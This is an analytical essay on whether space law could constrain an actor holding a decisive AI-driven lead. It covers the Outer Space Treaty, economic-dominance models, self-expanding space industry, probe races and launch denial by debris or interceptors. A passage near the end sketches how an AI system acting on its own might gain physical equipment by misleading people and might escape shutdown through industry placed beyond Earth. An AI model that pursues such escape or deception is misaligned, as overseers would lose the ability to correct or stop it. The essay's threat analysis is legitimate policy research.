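# Could Space Restraint Rules Bind an Actor with a Decisive AI Advantage?

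## What do the space rules require, and what stands behind them?

Space restraint rules limit what an actor may claim, use or launch in outer space. The main one in force, the non-appropriation rule in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, bars states from making the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of outer space their own. A proposed rule would require broad international consent before anyone sends a mission beyond the Solar System. Some researchers who study advanced AI are interested in both rules because they think there may be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise very fast. This could bring asteroid mining and interstellar flight within reach much sooner than space lawyers have assumed. It could also leave one actor so far ahead that nobody could punish it for breaking a rule.

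Suppose a state has joined the treaty and later signed an agreement not to launch self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. Some years later, its AI systems give it an enormous lead in industry and weapons. Its robots take over the richest asteroids, and its engineers start building probes for the nearest stars. Other governments protest, ask for talks and threaten to stop trading, but the state no longer needs anything they sell, and they have no force that could reach the asteroids. What did the state promise, and who could ever have held it to that?

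### The text of the treaty

Wikipedia's article on the *Outer Space Treaty* listed 118 parties in March 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. Most of the treaty's seventeen articles are only a paragraph or two long. Article I leaves outer space free for all states to explore and use "without discrimination of any kind", and requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries (United Nations, 2002). Article II bars states from making any part of space their own, including the Moon and the asteroids, whether by claiming sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". States on Earth have often acquired land by settling it and staying until others stopped objecting, and Article II rules this out in space.

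So a state may use an asteroid but cannot gain ownership of it through use. The treaty does not define where use becomes appropriation, and the line is especially hard to draw for self-replicating machines. Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects on its registry, and landing or building an object on a celestial body does not change who owns it. If a probe turned a small asteroid into ten thousand copies of itself, the probe's owner would arguably own all the copies, and no asteroid would be left for anyone to appropriate. The treaty does not settle whether this would count as appropriation.

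The treaty applies to companies only through governments. Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", including those of "non-governmental entities", which need authorisation and continuing supervision by "the appropriate State Party".

Article XVI lets any party withdraw from the treaty by writing to the depositary governments (London, Moscow and Washington), and the withdrawal takes effect one year after they receive the notice. The state need not give a reason and faces no penalty. A dominant state could therefore leave lawfully, as governments have already done with arms control treaties under similar clauses. Many international lawyers regard non-appropriation as customary law, which binds states whether or not they belong to the treaty. On that view, withdrawal would not free a state to claim the Moon. But customary law has no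 enforcement mechanism of its own, and a new rule about interstellar probes would have no custom behind it.

### Enforcement

The treaty set up no court, inspectorate or police. Its main procedure for disputes is consultation. Under Article IX, a state with reason to believe that its own plans could cause harmful interference with other states' activities must consult those states before going ahead, and a state worried about another state's plans "may request consultation". The treaty provides no further step if the talks fail.

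Article XII opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, but only after reasonable notice and "on a basis of reciprocity". A power that had the only bases there would lose little by refusing visitors, because there would be no one else's bases for it to visit. The article does not cover factories floating free in space. Article XI commits states to share information about their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", but leaves each state to judge what that means.

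General international law offers limited means of enforcing these rules. The UN Security Council could in principle respond to a threat to the peace, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its action. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The 1972 Liability Convention provides for a claims commission, but only for damage caused by space objects, and the commission's award is binding only if the disputing states have agreed that it should be. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, writes that if the United States and China claimed overlapping areas for Moon bases, they would have "no clear legal basis to adjudicate conflicting claims".

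Compliance therefore depends on the same incentives as in most of international law. A government refrains from claiming the lunar south pole because it wants other governments to do the same and to trust it in future negotiations. Other governments can also impose sanctions, meaning any penalty for breaking a rule, from lost trade to military force. The long record of compliance with Article II is weak evidence that these incentives would be enough, since no government has yet been able to profit from an asteroid. All of them weaken as one party pulls ahead, because it has less to fear from rival claims, less need for others' trust and less exposure to retaliation.

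A rule without an enforcer can still have effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that if exclusive grabs of space resources clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. The idea is that governments that would hesitate to act alone need a shared signal that it is time to act, and an open treaty breach can serve as one. This works only if the breach is unmistakable and happens before the lead is complete. The current law of space resources makes the first condition hard to meet.

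### Who owns what a miner digs up?

In 2015 the United States passed a law that gives American businesses the right to resources they extract in space. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan later. None of these states claims sovereignty over a celestial body. Defenders of the laws often compare mining in space with fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the ocean. The Artemis Accords are principles that NASA and partner countries drew up for activities on the Moon and beyond. Their signatories also affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", as quoted by the Stimson Center. China and Russia have not joined the Accords.

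Su's *Legality of Unilateral Exploitation of Space Resources under International Law* defends this reading at length, arguing that the principle of non-appropriation does not prohibit a state from exploiting resources on its own. *Space Resources*, a statement from the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), notes that an expert group in The Hague drafted its model rules on the understanding that such exploitation is allowed if miners respect Article II. The institute adds that any lasting human presence in space will need local water, oxygen and fuel, because bringing them from Earth is prohibitively expensive. That is a good reason to want extraction to be legal, but weak evidence that the 1967 treaty permits it.

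The Stimson Center disagrees, arguing that extraction implies ownership or a licence and that Article II rules out appropriation "by means of use". The usual reply is that Article II bars appropriating the asteroid but not ore that has been removed from it. Durrani, in a law review article on the American statute, divides the Article II problem into narrower questions: the status of resources still in place, extraction by private parties, and the power of a state to confer property rights. The last is perhaps the most difficult for those who think extraction is allowed, because a government that grants title to lunar ice appears to be exercising sovereignty over a place where it has agreed to have none.

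The Moon Agreement of 1979 does address the matter directly. It declares the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", bars anyone from owning resources still in place, and commits its parties to set up an international regime when exploitation is about to become feasible. It entered into force in 1984, but fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

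The permissive reading seems likely to win, because the text can support it and the countries most eager to mine have already legislated for it. But if a company may own whatever it removes, a state can use up an asteroid without claiming it. Article II would then restrict claims of title without limiting how much anyone takes. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the quantities. They estimate that solar farms in space that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output, and turned a tenth of that into useful work, would raise humanity's energy use more than a billionfold. An actor could reach that level without claiming any territory.

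The United Nations is trying to settle at least part of this. A working group under its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is drafting principles on space resources. According to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), the group is to finish in 2027, the committee is then to agree by consensus, and the General Assembly may adopt the result as a resolution. The first draft came out in March 2025. In July, UNOOSA's *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* separated the concepts on which members seemed to share an understanding from possible additions. Members disagreed about ownership. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a comment from an observer organisation, shows that by October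 members had still reached no common understanding on a sentence almost identical to the one in the Artemis Accords. The National Space Society (2025) reported that at the full committee's session that year, some states called the national mining laws incompatible with Article II and others defended them.

In April 2026, the group's chair, Steven Freeland, reported at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* that members were aiming for consensus by 2027. A consolidated draft followed in September. According to *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026), Freeland merged some of the earlier alternatives and dropped others, though governments may still revise the text. The first of six planned meetings took place on 24 September, and the rest are due before the subcommittee meets again in April 2027.

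Even a successful outcome will not bind anyone. Ünüvar describes the principles as non-binding, and a draft preamble that UNOOSA published in May 2025 contained a bracketed passage to the same effect. The consensus procedure also gives every member a veto, so a state that expects to lead in space mining can block any sentence that would constrain it.

### Missions beyond the Solar System

No rule in force limits the launch of interstellar probes. NASA put the two Voyager spacecraft on course out of the Solar System in 1977 without seeking other governments' consent, and Article I allowed the United States to do so. A launch today would be subject only to the treaty's general duties: supervision if a company carried it out, liability for damage, "due regard" for the interests of other states, and care to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies.

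To fill this gap, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that international agreements could permit missions beyond the Solar System only "with a high degree of international consensus". They do not say how much consensus would be needed, who would vote, or whether the rule would cover a small scientific probe. An agreement not to send out settling probes yet, or not without wide approval, is meant to give people time to work out, with the help of far more capable AI, how to govern settlement before it begins.

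Their case for hurrying is that a launch might use little of the Sun's energy and be irreversible. They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output, and they put the number of galaxies within reach at about ten billion. Since nothing travels faster than light, others could hardly overtake a first mover who left early enough. They also think a star system may be easier to defend than to take, in which case whoever arrives first might keep it indefinitely. Other states could contest a claim to an asteroid for years, but they could do very little about a probe already on its way to another star.

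*How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill's essay for the research organisation Forethought, offers some variants. New space laws or treaties could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the Solar System or claims resources there, or could allow such travel only after someone had verified that its purpose was scientific. Limits on grabbing resources within the Solar System might take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill also favours clauses that make new laws lapse unless governments renew them, because, he argues, nobody yet knows how best to use space. He presents all of these as ideas that nobody has vetted deeply.

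Both works suggest that a clause on interstellar travel could pass without much resistance because governments give the subject so little attention. Wording adopted early can last; the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has stood effectively unchanged for almost sixty years. But a government that accepts a clause because it expects never to need it has not considered what it would give up by complying, and may abandon the clause when it has to make that sacrifice. The other parties also could not impose the rule by amending the Outer Space Treaty, because under Article XV an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The one country with probes nearly ready could decline.

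### States, firms and AI systems

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The state in the example above has one, or something close to it. An actor may need less of a lead to break a space rule safely, because it only has to gain more from the breach than others could still make it lose. It could reach that point well before it could dominate everyone on Earth. A breach could also produce the advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country or company with only a temporary lead could grab resources in space first and come to dominate the rest without fighting anyone.

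How far the law could apply to such an actor depends on what kind of actor it is. The simplest case is a state that has joined the Outer Space Treaty. It made the commitment in its own name, other governments know whom to address, and it can formally withdraw under Article XVI. Several dozen states have never joined the treaty, and only customary international law applies to them.

Companies are not parties to the treaty, so their duties come from the licence and the national law of whichever government supervises them. The phrase "appropriate State Party" leaves room for argument about which government that is. A company might look for a lenient one, or incorporate in a country outside the treaty. It may not need to. MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, calls the current American stance on private extraction very permissive and finds it unclear which private uses of space resources would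 violate the treaty. The larger difficulty is that Article VI presupposes a state strong enough to control its companies. If a company held the decisive advantage, its government would still owe the rest of the world "continuing supervision" of that company but could not provide it.

The law treats an AI system as equipment, not as a legal subject. The treaty recognises states, international organisations and non-governmental entities, and an AI system's operator answers for what it does. This arrangement depends on an operator being in control. A system that had escaped its makers would have no legal capacity to sign a treaty, although some government might still be responsible for its activities in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that digital minds will by default have no legally protected rights or recognition. They see a case for granting some rights, including the right to make contracts,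 partly because an AI that can get what it wants by agreement has less reason to use deception or force. They add that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving AI systems more legitimate power to start from.

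## How could one actor get beyond the reach of sanctions?

An actor can ignore sanctions once it gains more from a breach than others could make it lose. Military conquest could bring it to that point, but other governments watch for conquest and the UN Charter forbids it. Less conspicuously, an economy might outgrow all the others, a company might build an industry in space powered by sunlight that nobody else is using, or a country might gain control over who can leave Earth. Most of the steps toward these outcomes break no current space rule.

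### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every thirty years. If they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks what would happen if AI broke this pattern. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more machine workers. Those workers produce more output, and the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth by much.

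He describes the output of each country with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Behind the curve is a simple rule: the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two countries that do not trade, one twice the size of the other, growing at first by 2% and 1% a year. After 25 years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller, after 40 years six times, and after 49 years about fifty times. In year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it obviously cannot hold all the way. Davidson needs it to hold only until output doubles every couple of years, and he thinks that mature technology could allow doublings within weeks.

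Trade changes the result because countries that trade freely share the benefits of each other's growth, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut itself off without falling behind. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Eight times a quarter is more than the whole world's output, so the comparison works only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's multiplies by eight. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

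No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on many other specialised suppliers, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover what they know. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut output to a third of its previous level everywhere. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half after the break, and if its economy was doubling every few weeks or months, it would soon recover. It could also threaten a break to get better terms, or reduce its trade gradually. An embargo, the usual penalty short of war, would therefore bring about part of a separation that the leader might choose anyway.

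### Would rivals catch up by copying?

Davidson is most troubled by the objection that followers can copy the leader. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that others had already developed. AI seems easy to copy too. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved as the model did more computing per answer, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

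A leading country that wanted to keep its technology from spreading would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, and AI is most valuable when it can direct them. An American company's AI might show German workers how to make advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. The US government could ban such sales, but that would make America poorer in the short run and might send the customers to Chinese suppliers. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks such an effort is most plausible from an American-led bloc that extended today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian rivals. A small group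 that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it.

How much copying helps depends on the followers' tools. If one country's AI had made technological progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of progress at the ordinary pace. Human engineers in other countries would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn how it worked, and by then it would be obsolete. But those countries might have good AI of their own, or rent it from the leader's companies, and AI that speeds up invention should also speed up imitation. So the argument depends on whether followers can get AI close to the best available while the lead still matters. Competition among the leader's companies makes this more likely, while a single national project could refuse to sell its AI to anyone who wanted to copy its products.

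Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being next. If 51 people out of a hundred can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. This might make a bloc hesitate, unless a shared ideology held it together or its members could bind themselves in advance. A single country has less to worry about, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

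### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, turns the contest between copying and compounding into a formal model. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware they run it on. When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, two equations decide whether the gaps close:

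dx/dt = φ + λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ_z z

Here x is the gap in AI quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. The terms φ and ξ represent a head start for the leader that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ sets how a gap changes on its own. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks because followers copy the leader, and if λ is positive, the gap grows faster as it gets larger. The term β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use.

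If both λs are negative, the gaps close unless β times ρ is larger than λₓ times λ_z. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both λs are −0.2, which means rapid copying, while β and ρ are both 0.9. β times ρ is then 0.81 and λₓ times λ_z is 0.04, so the leader pulls away despite the copying. In practice, a leader that expands this fast soon runs short of chips and electricity. The gap can then keep growing through investment, as higher income buys more hardware, which lets the leader use more AI and earn still more.

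Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Between 20% and 24% of runs returned to balance, and 39% to 62% reached a hundredfold gap in income within twenty years, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In the remaining runs the gap was growing slowly, and the leader was on average 30% richer after twenty years.

These shares are little evidence of how likely dominance is, and Sytsma is clear that the simulations are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five out of every eight draws were positive, and in this model a positive value always makes the gap grow. Most runs therefore assumed that AI improves itself faster the further ahead it is, including 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap. The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on guesses. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research makes software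 progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards the quality of AI in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after others have copied what they can. Davidson says he does not know that last fraction.

Sytsma's runs are more useful for comparing mechanisms. In 80 of the 82 runs that reached the hundredfold gap without self-improving AI, the leader got there by reinvesting in hardware. Sytsma also tested a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich, then does all it can to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it.

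A hundredfold gap in income would rule out most economic sanctions. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its spending in one year would equal the follower's total output over ten. Yet Sytsma stresses that such an advantage is not the same as the ability to coerce others. A country with one hundredth of the leader's income could still have nuclear weapons, and the model leaves out armies, alliances and deterrence. To be safe from every sanction, the leader would also need a missile defence or an industry that missiles could not reach.

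### How large and lasting are AI leads today?

In an essay that shares the RAND report's title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma notes that past technological leads wore away, such as Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. AI appeared to follow the same course in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. This is good evidence that a lead in model quality can be short, but much weaker evidence about dominance, because a country can match its rival's models and still have fewer chips to run them on and fewer businesses that use them.

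Recent changes in how AI works may make hardware more important. In Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, James Tillman discussed models that keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, even when they use far more than they did on any single task in training. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only within the previous year, and perhaps only in some fields. If it spreads, two countries with equally good models could get very different results, because the one with more chips could use a thousand times as much computing power on an important problem. A follower that had copied the model would still have to build the data centres.

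The evidence suggests that leads in AI models are short and that leads in hardware may be longer. Neither is close to putting anyone beyond the reach of sanctions, since every leading AI developer still depends on foreign suppliers. The concern is that a modest lead could grow large enough to do so if AI research accelerated sharply.

### Building an industry in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Whoever captured a substantial part of the rest would have an economy that nobody on Earth could match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this peaceful route to dominance with the way countries with better technology once made their advantage last by seizing land. Unlike conquest, taking resources in space might leave every other country as rich as before, so none would have an obvious harm to complain about.

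Davidson cautions that if the United States had 60% of world output, it might be able to take only 60% of the resources in space, especially if others saw what was at stake. Its share of the total would then stay the same, and it would need some winner-takes-all advantage in space to gain more. But a country that took resources only in proportion to its current size could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country had reached 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead. When it ran out of things to invent, others would catch up and its share would fall. If it had meanwhile taken 90% of the Solar System's resources, it could keep its lead after the technological gap had closed.

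An actor could get beyond the reach of sanctions by building industry that expands itself. Machines could mine asteroids, build solar collectors from the material, and use the power to mine more. Suppose the total collector area grows about eightyfold in four years and about 150-fold in five, doubling roughly every eight months. A rival that started four years late would need eighty times the original investment to draw level. If the first company had begun with $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion, or $75 billion if it started a year later. It might not be able to build and launch that much equipment in time.

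How long rivals have to respond depends heavily on the doubling time. *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, describes a scheme for dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors. It allows five years to make each generation of collectors. Harvesting the material takes 31 years, with 99% of it arriving in the last four. The project would look small for most of that time, so rivals might see no reason for alarm until they had only a few years left to respond. With far better robots, the whole process might take much less time.

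There are good reasons to doubt that one actor would get four years alone. Machines that can copy themselves in space can presumably also do so on Earth, and any country that had them would start expanding at once, because waiting even a year would be disastrous. An actor would therefore get a long head start only if its rivals lacked the technology or failed to notice what it was doing. The expansion could be hard to see, because collectors a few millimetres thick would be nearly invisible from Earth if they were edge-on, and the actor could explain whatever was visible as asteroid mining. Developing the machines would be much harder to hide, because the programme would probably be larger than Apollo. Mining, refining, chip-making and repair would all have to work together in deep space without people, and almost none of the necessary technology exists yet.

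Shortages and engineering problems could also slow exponential growth. The machines might have plenty of iron and silicon but too little propellant, or too little of some rare material their computers need. They would have to get rid of waste heat and survive years of radiation. These problems might stretch a doubling time of eight months into many years, and a head start would then matter much less.

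If the route worked, it might not favour the strongest economy. A country falling behind on Earth could put a far larger share of its resources into space and get there first. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast episode, Davidson and Avi Parrack, who had worked on space governance at Forethought, discussed whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. They also discussed advantages of arriving early, such as first choice of scarce orbital positions and more chances to learn from mistakes.

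On the permissive reading of Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, every step of this is lawful, and no treaty limits how much sunlight anyone may gather. One actor could shade a rival's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the rival could only ask for consultations.

### Racing for other stars

Whoever launches probes first does not necessarily win the race to other stars. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out what should happen if two groups from the same civilisation, starting from the same place at the same time, both tried to settle as much of the universe as possible. He assumed that both had reached the limits of technology and could turn matter entirely into energy. If a group makes a fraction f of its material into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, the probes travel at

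v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. A group with more material can send probes of the same mass to all the same places and still have energy left to make them faster. It arrives first everywhere, and the poorer group gets nothing.

The poorer group could aim for only a few targets, with fewer and faster probes. If the richer group saw this, it could do the same for those targets and win them too, though it would do somewhat worse elsewhere. The result therefore depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. It also holds less well when probes approach the speed above which collisions with dust would destroy them. At that limit, extra resources can't make probes usefully faster, so the outcome depends more on chance, and launching first helps.

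Sandberg also shows how the weaker group could win if the stronger one blundered. In his example, the stronger group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends its probes straight to a destination 200 light years away. They travel at 83% of the speed of light and arrive after about 240 years. The weaker group's probes can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so going straight there would take them about 360 years. But if the weaker group first collects resources around nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. The stronger group could have done the same. Nearby resources therefore matter most at first, even to an actor that cares mainly about distant galaxies.

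Launching early matters less over long distances, because a faster probe has more time to catch up. A later probe with speed v₂ overtakes an earlier one with speed v₁ if L/v₁ > d + L/v₂, where L is the distance and d is the delay. Over a billion light years, a gain of a billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. Over four light years, going from 50% to 60% of the speed of light saves sixteen months. A well-resourced leader could therefore let others talk for years about settling distant galaxies without falling behind, provided that its technology was still improving. It would have more reason to hurry to nearby stars.

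A weaker power has more reason to launch early and in secret, since it would lose an open race. A limit on probe launches might therefore suit the leader, at least for distant missions, and the first to break it might be an actor that was falling behind. All this assumes that nobody can take resources once another group has claimed them. Sandberg's reason for assuming this is that a defender could destroy its resources before an invader got them, so an invader would never gain anything. An attacker that wanted only to harm the defender might invade anyway.

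### Keeping others on the ground

An actor with a base in space might try to stop everyone else from leaving Earth. Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author, studied one way of doing this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025): filling the orbits around Earth with so much debris that rockets could no longer get through. His model gives the expected number of fatal collisions for one rocket as

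E[C] = nσvT

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed of the fragments relative to the rocket, and T is the time it spends among them. Multiplying σ, v and T gives the volume of space that the rocket sweeps through, and multiplying by n gives the number of fragments in its way. The chance of getting through unharmed is e^(−E[C]).

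Moorhouse estimates from the rate at which debris disables satellites that each square metre of a spacecraft currently suffers about 10⁻¹¹ fatal hits a second. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres crosses the most crowded thousand kilometres in about 500 seconds, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ expected fatal collisions, or one lost rocket in two million launches. The risk is tiny because the rocket spends only minutes in the region where satellites spend years.

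Even Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which fragments hit satellites and break them into more fragments, would not stop a country from sending rockets beyond Earth orbit. Under Moorhouse's pessimistic assumptions, space would be 500,000 times as dangerous as it is today, and the expected number of collisions per rocket, E[C], would rise to 0.25. About 78% of rockets would still get through. A country could make up for the losses by launching about 28% more rockets, although operating satellites would be far harder.

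Deliberate sabotage could be much worse. An attacker could release pellets about a millimetre across, too small to track but heavy enough to wreck an unprotected rocket. Each kilogram of pellets would add about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to the expected number of collisions per rocket, so an average of ten collisions would take roughly 58,000 tonnes. If every hit were fatal, a rival would then need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that one succeeded. An average of a hundred collisions would take about 580,000 tonnes and make success practically impossible. (Moorhouse gives 58,000 tonnes for a hundred collisions, an error in converting from kilograms that also makes his cost estimates ten times too low.) All the payloads launched in 2024 came to about 2,000 tonnes, so even the smaller amount would be an enormous undertaking, requiring nearly 400 flights of a large rocket such as SpaceX's Starship.

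Shielding would make the pellets much less effective. A thin outer sheet shatters a fast-moving pellet into a cloud, which spreads the impact over a much larger area of the wall behind it. For a rocket the size of a Falcon 9, Moorhouse estimates that an aluminium wall 0.66 centimetres thick would be enough behind such a sheet, and fuel tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. If shields stopped 99% of dangerous pellets, the expected number of damaging collisions per rocket would fall from a hundred to one, and more than a third of rockets would survive. The attacker would also wreck its own satellites, and would have to keep adding pellets as air resistance brought them down. Other countries would see hundreds of suspicious launches and could attack the launch sites. Moorhouse concludes that rockets would probably get through, although he is less sure they would if the pellets were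 designed to pierce shields.

He did not analyse weapons that shoot rockets down, and he thinks they could be far more effective. The United States now plans to build such weapons as part of Golden Dome, its proposed missile defence system. According to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space Virtual Transcript* (2025), the plan calls for large numbers of interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles while their engines are still burning. The podcast Arms Control Wonk compares the idea with Brilliant Pebbles, an American design from the Cold War. Each interceptor would wait in orbit inside a protective "life jacket", detect a launch with its own sensor, and leave the jacket to chase the missile.

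A rocket on its way to orbit is just as exposed as a missile. It is hot, fragile and full of fuel, and it has to climb out of Earth's gravity while the defender's interceptors are already in orbit. But the interceptors must circle the whole planet, so only a few are near any one launch site at a given moment. A rival could try to use up those few by firing many rockets at once from the same place.

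Control over launches is also becoming more concentrated. Forethought's notes to its November podcast suggest that SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. Davidson and Parrack discussed whether the United States could use this capacity to keep rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

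The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional interceptors. A state could legally deploy a full system of interceptors and would breach Article I only when it used them to stop a peaceful launch. Spreading debris on purpose would also violate the treaty's duty to show due regard for others. By the time of the breach, other states might have lost their strongest means of responding, because interceptors that can stop a rocket bound for the Moon may also be able to stop nuclear missiles, the one sanction that economic growth alone could not remove.

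### A state, a firm or an AI system?

States have the best chance of combining these routes. A large state has factories, territory, an army and launch sites, and it can order its companies not to sell to rivals. It would probably need allies to produce more than half of world output, and its own companies would resist restrictions on their sales. Controlling launches requires less economic dominance, and the United States may come close to that control through SpaceX's success alone.

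A company would find it easier to coordinate its own behaviour but much harder to acquire enough physical equipment. Davidson imagines a company that gains a monopoly on the best AI, and with it nearly all of the world's effective mental labour. The world's factories, machines and other productive capital are worth about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would have to double every month to exceed that total, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson at first expected capital to double in about a year just after AI matches human abilities. He now thinks faster growth is more plausible, because AI might have improved well beyond that level by the time the company began expanding. He still considers it unlikely that a company would succeed. Its government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, and would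 know where the factories were.

A self-expanding mining operation in space could start small, but it would at first still be within that government's reach. The company would need a licence and a launch site, and its first machines would depend on supplies from Earth for years. A government could stop the project easily at the beginning and perhaps not at all later on. A large launch company could in principle spread debris, though Moorhouse doubts that anyone could hide so many launches full of pellets.

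An AI system acting on its own would start with even less, since it would own no territory or factories and its operator could in principle turn it off. Copies of one system might, however, share the same aims and keep secrets better than a human organisation with thousands of employees. To use these advantages, the system would have to acquire physical equipment through people who mistook its purposes, or through a company or government that already relied on it. Sytsma's model excludes this case by assuming that AI stays under control. Industry in space would be especially valuable to such a system because nobody there could switch it off. A government that let its AI run self-expanding factories beyond Earth might therefore put them out of its rivals' reach but later lose control of them itself.

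## When would the winner still gain by keeping the bargain?

While two rivals are roughly level, both may want a restraint rule, because either could turn out to be the loser. Once one of them wins, the rule requires the winner to leave alone something it could take, and the loser cannot enforce the rule. The winner might still keep the bargain if cheating carried some risk that victory had not removed, or if complying meant giving up very little.

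### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

War destroys wealth and lives, so two states should in principle always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes don't. One reason is that states hide their strength and so disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem: even states that know everything about each other may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement.

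Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff, neither has any reason to believe the other. Knowing they will meet every day for years doesn't make the promise more believable, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate.

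The same problem can arise without any surprise attack if one side expects to grow stronger. Suppose two states share the income from a disputed territory, and one of them expects its chance of winning a war to rise next year from 50% to 90%. It would like to promise to keep today's terms. But next year its rival would accept much worse terms to avoid a war it would probably lose, so the stronger state would gain by demanding them. The rival can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight now, while the odds are even.

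Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this happens. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy. In the example Δ is 0.4, so the declining state would fight if it expected the war to destroy less than about 29% of what the two were sharing. A nuclear war would presumably destroy far more, and the declining state would then give way. That would keep the peace without making the promise any more credible, since the stronger state would get its better terms anyway.

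This problem does not require bad intentions, since Fearon assumes that the two states understand each other perfectly and both want to avoid the costs of war. One of his examples is the growth of Russian military power before 1914, which German leaders feared. Russia might have liked to head off an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans. But everyone knew that once Russia was stronger, Austria would have to accept a more aggressive Russian policy there, so Fearon thinks the promise was not worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

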